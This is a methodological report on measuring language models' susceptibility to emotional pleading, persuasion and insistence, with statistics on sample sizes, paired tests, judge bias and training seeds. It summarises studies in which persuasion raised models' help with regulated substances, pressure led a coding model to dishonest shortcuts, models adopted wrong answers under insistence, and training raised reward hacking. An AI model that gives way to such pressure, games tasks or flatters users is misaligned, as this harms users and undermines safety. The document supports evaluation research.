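Two other large experiments found no increase from emotional wording, but neither measured harmful compliance. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, studied how often models give in when a user insists on an answer. They asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off, then pushed a particular answer three times in the same conversation. For questions with a known answer, the pushed answer was wrong. They measured the share of conversations in which the model's last reply endorsed the pushed answer, excluding those in which its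 first reply already had.

In the plain condition, the user repeated the answer more and more directly. In the four emotional conditions, each push began with one short extra sentence, such as "I feel hopeless about this."

| Condition | Adopted the pushed answer |
|---|---|
| Plain repetition | 15.0% |
| Constant joy | 12.8% |
| Constant despair | 14.9% |
| Joy turning to despair | 11.6% |
| Anxiety turning to relief | 13.6% |

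Adoption averaged 13.2% across the emotional conditions. In a comparison matched by model and question, emotional wording lowered adoption by 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.6. Yang and colleagues calculated that interval by resampling questions, so it does not include variation from the choice of emotional sentences. Treating the four emotional conditions as the sample gives an unmatched difference of −1.8 ± 2.2 points, before allowing for noise in the plain condition. The data therefore do not support an increase and only weakly support a general decrease.

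The plain condition already contained three rounds of insistence, the last of which began with "Please", so this comparison leaves out much of what people mean by emotional pressure. The study measured only what a sentence about feelings adds to that insistence, not the difference between an emotional conversation and a neutral one.

An average can also hide differences between wordings. The study's eight logical-fallacy conditions averaged 12.9%. Among them, claiming that everyone else agrees gave 17.4%, while telling the model that it must either agree or not care about helping gave 9.1%. Testing only one of these would have led to a different conclusion about fallacies in general.

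The type of question mattered far more than the wording. Models adopted the answer they were pushed toward in 1.3% of conversations about simple facts and 77.0% of those about personal choices, such as whether to relax with a bath or a walk. Removing the type of question from the researchers' statistical model reduced a measure of fit by 0.485, compared with 0.009 for removing the pressure tactic.

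Emotion did seem to have a large effect in one part of the data. When the user's mood turned from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement of the user's personal choice fell from 85% after the first push to 30% after the second. Under constant despair, it was 72% after the second push. Each rate comes from only 14 to 24 conversations, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to noise. Endorsement may have fallen because a user who becomes hopeless about a choice gives the model a reason to advise against it.

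### Praise, threats and reasoning tests

In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues measured the accuracy of five models on questions from four reasoning benchmarks, with positive, negative or neutral framing. The positive and negative versions came in three levels of intensity. The researchers ran 28,000 trials and fixed four hypotheses before they started.

Positive and negative framing gave almost identical accuracy. The difference was 0.04 points in favour of positive framing, with an interval from −0.34 to +0.42.

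Pairing narrowed that interval. About half the variance in the results (0.51) was between questions, because some questions are much harder than others. With 12,000 positive and 12,000 negative trials, an analysis that treated all trials as unrelated would have an error of about ±0.8 points, compared with about ±0.4 for the paired analysis. Getting the same precision without pairing would take nearly five times as many trials.

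Accuracy was 88.9% with the neutral version and 1.3 to 1.4 points lower with both kinds of emotional framing. The p-value was about 0.02 before correction for multiple tests and 0.06 after it. The neutral version had only 4,000 trials, so it contributed most of the noise in this comparison. The researchers later added a control with distracting text that was not emotional, and its results suggest that any irrelevant text may lower accuracy a little.

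The experiment also tested a claim from the 2023 work on EmotionPrompt, which reported improvements of 8% to 115% from adding emotional sentences to prompts. According to Joshi and colleagues, those figures came from only 13 to 20 questions. With 20 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is 11 points, so large apparent improvements can easily occur by chance. The new experiment used 200 to 1,319 questions in each comparison and found no improvement.

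These results are strong evidence against a large effect of praise or threats on accuracy. They are less informative about refusals, because a reasoning problem does not trigger safety training that a plea might overcome, and a plea cannot enable a model to do a calculation beyond its ability.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the starting rate. The persuasion prompts added 16 points and the stressful stories added only one, but the two effects look much more alike when measured as changes in the odds (successes divided by failures).

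| Study | What the rate measures | Comparison | With framing | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | At least partial help with a regulated substance | 35.3% | 51.3% | 1.9 |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Harmful requests answered | 1.58% | 2.61% | 1.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Pushed answers adopted | 15.0% | 13.2% | 0.9 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Correct answers | 88.9% | about 87.5% | 0.9 |

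Multiplying the odds by 1.9 would raise a rate of 1.58% to only 3.0%, so most of the gap between the first two rows could come from the choice of requests. These odds are calculated from average rates and can differ from the typical change for a single request. Meincke and colleagues tested every candidate substance in a pilot and chose six for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it produces larger increases than a standard set of harmful requests would.

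In their 2025 study, persuasion raised GPT-4o's compliance from 23% to 33%, but this excludes 22 of the 49 combinations of request and persuasion principle. In 12 of those, the model always complied with the control prompt, and in the other 10 it never complied with either version. Averaged over all 49, the increase would be at most about 6 points. Consistent refusal also helps explain why distress barely changed harmful compliance in *EmoRSS*, where no calm prompt succeeded.

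The starting rate does not explain Yang and colleagues' result, because doubling the odds from 15.0% would have given a rate of about 26%. A better explanation is that their emotional sentences added almost no information. The persuasion prompts changed who was asking, what other people do or what the model had already agreed to. Any of these could make a request seem more acceptable, even to a reader who doesn't care about the user's feelings.

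A small coding experiment supports this explanation. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a 0.8-billion-parameter model four programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages. Usman tested each message in 20 runs, five per task, and searched the final replies for phrases that suggest a shortcut.

| Follow-up message | Replies with shortcut phrases |
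|---|---|
| Pressure | 11 of 20 |
| Urgency | 3 of 20 |
| Threat | 2 of 20 |
| Shame | 0 of 20 |
| Calm | 0 of 20 |

The difference between pressure and calm is too large to be run-to-run noise. But the pressure message told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the calm message asked for the most truthful answer. That permission is the likely cause, and Usman reads the result the same way. Urgency is a fairer test of emotion, though that message also asked for something that worked on the visible inputs. If urgency and calm had the same true rate, a split as uneven as 3 shortcuts to 0 would happen about 23% of the time. The shame message, which gave the least practical information, produced no shortcuts in 20 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 16%.

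*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested content and tone separately in decisions governed by explicit rules. It compared emotional stories with neutral text of similar length (within 10%). The stories changed decisions by a Cohen's h of 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points for a rate near 50%. When the researchers changed the evidence instead, the models responded appropriately 84.4% of the time, so they were able to change their decisions. Emotion may have less effect on rule-bound decisions than on borderline requests.

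This account explains the effect of the stressful stories less well, because they contained no information about the harmful requests. The effect is small and may be partly due to the stories being about danger, but it is the best evidence so far that emotional context can raise harmful compliance without giving the model a reason to help.

The way researchers choose their wordings can widen the gap further. Meincke and colleagues looked for versions that newer models would not recognise as persuasion, while Yang and colleagues fixed their sentences in advance and used them on every model. Zhao and colleagues set even stricter limits when they added emotional sentences to mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote the sentences under instructions not to change any number, fact or difficulty in the problem. An attacker would choose wordings as Meincke and colleagues did, so their approach better estimates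 the risk from a determined user. Stricter limits on wording are better for estimating the effect of emotion alone.

None of these experiments measured how much pleading helps a user get a model to comply with requests it sometimes refuses. To measure this, an evaluator could use a neutral pilot to choose borderline requests, as in the persuasion study. The evaluator could then test at least ten pleas in the user's message, pairing each with a version that states the same facts without the emotion. Calculating the effect for each pair would show whether pleas work on average and how much their effects differ.

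## When one model or training method can be called more robust

"More robust to pleading" can mean having a lower ASR under pleading or having a smaller framing effect, which is the change in ASR when pleading is added. Suppose model A helps with 1% of neutral requests and 4% of pleading ones, while model B helps with 7% of both. A company choosing a model for a crisis helpline would prefer A because its ASR under pleading is lower. A researcher studying whether safety training withstands emotion would care more that B has the smaller framing effect, since pleading quadruples A's rate and doesn't change B's.

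### How many requests a comparison needs

An evaluator planning a comparison chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. If each model answers its own set of n requests once, the number needed is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

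Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A measured gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors larger than that, the measured gap will pass the threshold four times in five.

| True rates | Requests per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 7% and 4% | 900 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

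In three of these rows, one model is twice as vulnerable as the other, but the number of requests needed grows more than tenfold as successes become rarer. Common safety datasets have 100 to 500 prompts, which is too few for the last two rows.

A claim about framing effects involves four rates:

(emotional A − neutral A) − (emotional B − neutral B)

This difference of differences includes the noise from all four rates. If they are about equally noisy, its squared standard error is twice that of a simple difference, so the same precision takes twice as many requests in each cell (one model with one version of the prompts), and there are four cells instead of two. For example, if pleading raises A from 5% to 10% and leaves B at 5%, detecting the difference takes about 730 requests per cell, or 2,900 in total, compared with 860 in total for a simple comparison of 10% with 5%.

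### Using the same requests for both models

Testing both models on the same requests reduces these numbers, just as it does when comparing two versions of a prompt. Miller gives a formula that also allows for repeated runs:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A ÷ K_A + σ²_B ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across requests, of the true difference between the models. The other terms are each model's average variance between runs, divided by its number of runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

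Pairing helps more when the same requests tend to succeed against both models. The table shows how many requests are needed to detect a difference of 3 points in the running example, where the mean rate is 10% and the standard deviation across requests is 20 points. It uses the correlations that Chang and colleagues found, which were about 0.8 for models from different pretraining runs and 0.98 for models from the same one.

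| Design | 1 run per request | 10 runs per request |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests for each model | 1,570 | 780 |
| Same requests, correlation 0.8 | 1,010 | 230 |
| Same requests, correlation 0.98 | 890 | 100 |

Pairing again helps most when each request is run several times. Wang found the same pattern in millions of answers to capability tests. In paired comparisons, generating answers usually added more noise than choosing questions, so averaging several runs considerably increased statistical power.

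With one run per request, McNemar's test compares two models the same way it compares two prompts. Its power depends on how many requests the models disagree on, not on how many they answer. If they disagree on only five, even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level.

*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorization for AI agents, reports this limit. Each of its comparisons has 45 paired scenarios, and a table lists the smallest significant split and the smallest reliably detectable effect for each plausible number of disagreements. It also flags results that are significant but too small to detect reliably. If the measured effect in such a result were the true effect, a repeat with the same number of scenarios would have only a 50% to 80% chance of reaching significance again.

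### Four per cent against seven, with numbers

This table shows, for each sample size, whether model A can be called more robust than model B in the opening example, where attacks that used pleading succeeded on 4% of requests for A and 7% for B. The last column assumes that both models received the same requests, with 3% succeeding on both models, 1% only on A and 4% only on B.

| Requests per model | 95% interval for the gap, separate requests | p-value, separate requests | p-value, same requests |
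|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.3 to 9.3 points | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 200 | −1.5 to 7.5 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

Results from 100 or 200 requests are not enough to call A more robust. Results from 500 are reasonable evidence that it is, and strong evidence if both models received the same requests. A test with 100 separate requests per model would detect a true gap of this size only about 15% of the time, so a non-significant result from such a test is weak evidence that the models are equally robust.

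These figures apply only to the plea tested. Suppose the gap between the models varies from plea to plea with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one plea and 1,000 separate requests per model, the interval for pleading in general is 3 ± 4.4 points, so the ranking is still undecided.

### Significant in one model and not in another

Evaluators often test the framing effect in each model separately and call a model resistant if its effect is not significant. The FreakOut-LLM study shows what is wrong with this. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that stressful stories significantly raised the ASR in five of ten models. These are six of the ten:

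| Model | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.52 | 3.09 | 1.73 to 5.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.25 | 1.38 | 1.04 to 1.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 | 2.17 | 1.02 to 4.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 2.21 | 0.49 to 9.96 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.08 | 1.40 | 0.29 to 6.75 |
| Phi-4 | −0.04 | 0.80 | 0.15 to 4.37 |

Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the safety training of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 may partly resist emotional manipulation, because none of the three showed a significant effect. But Claude's odds ratio is slightly higher than Gemini's, which was significant. Claude's interval is wide because the model rarely complied. The published figures imply 2 successes in 1,040 responses after neutral texts and 11 in 2,600 after stressful ones.

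To compare two models, an evaluator has to test the difference between their effects. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of an odds ratio is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92, which gives 0.30 for Qwen and 0.77 for Claude. The test is then

z = (ln 3.09 − ln 2.21) ÷ √(0.30² + 0.77²) ≈ 0.4

A difference needs a z of about 2 to be reliable. Stress may have shifted Claude's odds as much as Qwen's, or more. A test of whether all ten models could share one odds ratio gives a p-value of about 0.3, so on this scale the data are not good evidence that the models differ.

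The same two models do differ in percentage points. Qwen's rise exceeds Claude's by 2.29 points, with a standard error of about 0.54 (z = 4.2). Both calculations treat responses as independent, although the study had only five stressful and two neutral texts. The two results are compatible because Claude's neutral rate was only about 0.2%, compared with Qwen's 1.25%, so even tripling Claude's odds would have added less than half a point.

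The scale can also change the ranking. Llama had the second-largest rise in points of the ten models, but its odds ratio ranked eighth. Points suit estimates of how many extra harmful responses emotion will cause. Odds are fairer for testing a claim that a training method makes models less sensitive to emotion, because a model that refuses nearly everything will show a small rise in points however sensitive it is. Evaluators who choose the scale after seeing the results can often get the answer they prefer, so the evaluation plan should specify the scale.

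*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether agent scaffolds change safety by the same amount in every model. A single test of the interaction between model and scaffold overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis of equal effects, and still did when the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. This result makes a table of separate effects for each model much easier to interpret.

### Many models and many framings

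*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) explains that it needs a correction for multiple comparisons because ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally robust, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Testing each pair separately under several emotional tones would multiply that number.

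The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection against any false finding. It sorts the p-values of m tests, compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ m and the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For the ten models in FreakOut-LLM, Qwen3-8B's effect remains clearly significant after correction, Mistral Medium 3.1's is borderline, and the other three effects that were significant before correction no longer are.

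With a simple correction for multiple comparisons across 45 pairs, each pair needs about 2.1 times as many requests to reach 80% power as a single comparison would. Evaluators can avoid much of this increase by naming one or two main comparisons in advance and presenting the rest as exploratory.

### Showing that a model is no less robust

Developers often want to show that a cheaper or faster version of a model is as safe as the original. A non-significant difference does not show this, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with models shrunk to save memory, recommends an equivalence test instead. The evaluator sets a margin beforehand, such as 2 points, and runs two one-sided tests to rule out a larger difference in either direction. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval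 for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall inside the equivalence margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, two of the scaffolds had statistically significant effects on safety, but both effects were equivalent to zero within 2 points. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's margin of 10.

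Showing that one model is "no less robust" than another requires only one of the two tests, because only an increase in the ASR matters. If both models have a true ASR of 5% and the margin is 2 percentage points, reaching 80% power requires about 1,470 separate requests per model. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many.

The equivalence margin has to suit the ASR being compared. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used a margin of 3 percentage points to test whether a method for speeding up responses affects safety. That would be too generous for a model with an ASR of 2%, which could double without crossing the margin. Two of the study's 27 comparisons also failed the equivalence test although the observed difference was exactly zero, because the scores were at the ceiling, where the textbook interval breaks down. Both were capability tests, but the same problem arises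 when an ASR is near zero.

Equivalence testing also shows that Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR rose by less than a point under stress for these particular stories, since even a 95% interval for the rise stays below 1 point. The odds of a successful attack may still have risen severalfold.

### One trained model per method

Researchers comparing training methods also have to account for randomness in training. If they train only one model with each method, the difference between the models' attack success rates combines the effect of the method with chance variation between the two training runs. Testing the models on more requests cannot separate these effects.

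The 2025 study by Fraser and colleagues shows how much results can vary by chance. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral's 7B model on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary questions and answers. Each had 14,624 pairs and no safety-related questions. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) with each of five random seeds, saving the model after every epoch. Together with a follow-up experiment, this produced 150 saved models. The models responded to the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and the benchmark's judge counted the requests they fulfilled.

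Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests for both models and both datasets, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The gap between 73% and 82% mentioned earlier came from Llama after four epochs on Dolly. It was the widest of many gaps, so it overstates the usual spread. Still, a paper with only one model per method could have presented that 9-point difference as the benefit of a new safety technique.

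The choice of training seed could also have changed a conclusion about temperature. The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped heavily, so a researcher with a single trained model might have found the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no visible difference. Results also varied across repeated tests of the same saved model, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

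In the follow-up experiment on why harmless data weakens safety, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This kept the training procedure but removed the unfamiliar content. The share of fulfilled requests rose far less, and after one epoch on Dolly's questions it was lower than before training. The loss of safety therefore seems to come mostly from the content of the human-written answers.

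In a smaller test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning, the reverse of the main result. Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI adds its own safeguards to the service. An outside researcher can't separate the effect of such safeguards from the effect of a training method.

Chang and colleagues compared recipes for pretraining data by the average rate at which models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. When they estimated a recipe's average from one model, the standard error was 3.4 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. When they compared two recipes using one model each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. The two models' rates would have to differ by about 9.5 points to show convincingly that one recipe is more robust, or 5.5 points with three pretraining runs per recipe.

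Those figures include random variation from pretraining. Most safety methods start from an existing pretrained model, so only the later training varies between runs. The variance shares Chang and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 points from that stage alone. But the result then applies only to that pretrained model, and the ranking of attacks could change on another. The most successful jailbreak template stayed the same in 67% of pairs that differed only in the safety-training seed, and in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs.

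### What several training seeds can show

More safety papers now train with several seeds. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trained a small Qwen model three times with its own method and three times with the standard one. Its measure of how much safety depends on the prompt template was 23.8 ± 2.4 with the standard method and 11.9 ± 1.0 with the new one. The gap of about 12 points is large enough to be convincing, even though the interval around it is about ±5 points with only three seeds per method.

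*SafeEvo* (2026) used four seeds per condition to compare safety training applied to a selected "circuit" of the model with the same training applied to a random part of equal size. On Llama, the worst circuit model had an ASR of 8.8% on 159 HarmBench requests, and the best of 18 random ones had 11.3%. That difference, 14 successes against 18, is far too small to show that one of those two models is more robust than the other. But all four circuit models had a lower ASR than all 18 random ones, which would happen by chance only once in 7,315 times if the choice of part made no difference.

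Complete separation, where every model from one method beats every model from the other, is weaker evidence when there are fewer models. If the methods are equally robust, it happens one time in ten with three models per method and one time in 126 with five.

Some studies measure only part of the variance that matters for a comparison. *HARC* (2026) trained its own method with three seeds and most of the alternatives with one. The three seeds show that the new method is stable, but an alternative trained once might have had an unlucky run. *SHARD* (2026) lacked the resources to retrain seven models several times, so it resampled the finished models' responses, and acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining.

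Running two seeds can at least show roughly how much results vary between runs. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), changing the seed moved the rate of unsafe responses by up to 2.3 points and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts by up to 8. A claim about needless refusals may therefore need more seeds than a claim about unsafe responses.

Averages can also hide training runs that go wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a method that reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, but made it worse in about a fifth of runs. A developer who plans to train and release only one model would need to know how often the method makes reward hacking worse, as well as the average.

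Resampling the test prompts does not reveal variation between training runs, because the trained models stay the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute than retraining everything. It estimates the variance between seeds from the conditions that have several, pools the estimates and adds the result to the intervals for conditions with only one. This assumes that all conditions are about equally variable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of capability, found training variance about twice as large as the variance its usual error bars covered, so leaving it out can seriously understate the uncertainty.

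### A safety claim on public data

Published comparisons can fail for reasons unrelated to seeds. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 claim by Guan and colleagues that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models do. They estimated the scores of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published graph.

| Public test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
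|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (StrongREJECT) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The claim holds only if both differences are real, and the second is not significant. Beyer and colleagues consider the overall finding sound only because Guan and colleagues also had larger internal datasets.

Their test treats the two models' results as unrelated, although both answered the same prompts. A paired test could have reached either conclusion. o1 failed on 18 harmless prompts and Claude on 28. If Claude also failed on at least 13 of o1's 18, McNemar's test would be significant. With less overlap it would not be. Publishing the verdict for each prompt would have settled the matter. (Neither analysis would prove that a particular training method caused the difference, since two companies built the models in different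 ways.)

The choice of judge mattered more. The p-value of 0.004 came from an automated judge. Human judges found that o1 resisted 92% of the harmful requests and Claude 90%, a difference with a p-value of 0.38. The automated judge underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5.

### When the judge errs differently by model

This is a real case of the problem Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate with an example, in which two models both have a true ASR of 50% but appear to have rates of 46% and 60%. With 1,000 requests per model, that false 14-point gap would be more than six standard errors.

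If people have measured the judge's errors on each model, the evaluator can reverse them:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. The corrected success rate is (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16) for the first model and (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) for the second, which are both 50%.

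The same judge would shrink both models' framing effects by the same proportion. The denominator is 60 points for both, so a true effect of 10 points would appear as 6. The false positives cancel when the evaluator subtracts the neutral rate from the emotional one. All of this assumes that emotional framing does not change the judge's error rates, but it might. For example, a judge that classifies a model's plain refusals correctly may misclassify the long, comforting replies the model gives to distressed prompts.

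Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. They cite an earlier finding that two kinds of judge often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as compliance but rarely did so for other models. Large biases also occur in careful studies. Chang and colleagues measured an average non-refusal rate of 52.8% with their main judge and corrected it to 27.8% through an audit.

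A judge can also identify compliance correctly but miss differences in harm. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults, fine-tuned Llama produced a vague sentence about the economy and Mistral produced a list of abuse. Their judge counted both responses as fulfilling the request, but Google's toxicity scorer rated them 0.04 and 0.90. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning and safety can change with the benchmark and the judge.

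### When a small test is enough

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that requiring larger test datasets could shut out university groups, because some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries per prompt. Training takes even more computation. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

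Small tests are often enough. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 50 requests, the true rate is almost certainly above 92%. A gap between 50% and 20% can be reliably detected with about 40 requests per model. One confirmed harmful response proves that a failure exists, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism because it isn't meant as measurement. A developer who learns that a particular plea extracts dangerous instructions can act on it without knowing how often it works.

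The objection that more testing takes too many resources is weakest for emotional framing. Emotional pleas need no automated search, so each attempt requires only one response and one verdict. Their effects are also often only a few percentage points, which small tests can miss. For claims about training, Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether training one model five times may be more useful than training five models once each. It is more useful for showing that one training method is safer than another, as long as both methods get the extra runs.

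### A protocol

We calculated the numbers below for this report, and they are not a published standard. We used the running example, in which the mean ASR is 10%, the standard deviation across requests is 20 points and the correlation between models is 0.8. We also assumed that the difference between models varies by 2 points from plea to plea, and that a new training seed moves a model's ASR by 2 points.

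| Claim | Requests | Wordings | Runs | Training seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has a much lower ASR than B | 50 | 4 pleas | 1 per request and plea | 1 | about 8.5 points |
| A has a lower ASR under pleading | 300 | 10 pleas | 1 per request and plea | 1 | about 3 points |
| A has a smaller framing effect | 300 | 10 pleas, 10 neutral partners | 1 per request and wording | 1 | about 3.5 points |
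| One training method is more robust | 300 | 10 pleas, 10 neutral partners | 2 pleas and their partners per request, for each trained model | 5 per method | about 5 points |

The last two rows each require 12,000 responses. In the last row, the evaluator rotates the pleas so that every trained model receives all ten, and every request appears with all ten across the five seeds.

1. Before testing, write down the claim, the scale (points or odds), the main comparison and, for "no less robust", the margin.
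2. Choose 300 distinct requests, without near-copies. Use a neutral pilot to check that the models do not refuse all of them every time.
3. Have several writers produce the ten pleas. Give each plea a neutral partner that states the same facts.
4. Run both models on the same requests and wordings, in the same period, at the temperature people will use.
5. Have people check a random sample of verdicts for each model, without knowing which model wrote the response. A hundred per model will expose a large bias. To correct a gap of a few points takes about 500 per model, and the smallest reliable difference in ASR then rises from about 3 points to 4.5.
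6. Calculate the difference for each request and for each plea, with standard errors that cluster by both. For training methods, also average each trained model's results and compare the five averages with the other five.
7. Correct for every comparison beyond the main one, and report any-of-k rates separately from one-shot rates.
8. Publish the verdict for each request, wording, run and seed.

If the models' attack success rates are closer to 1% than to 10%, the evaluator should first use a pilot to recalculate how many requests the comparison needs. If one model's rate is 1%, another's cannot be 3 points lower, and detecting a difference of half a point may take several thousand requests.
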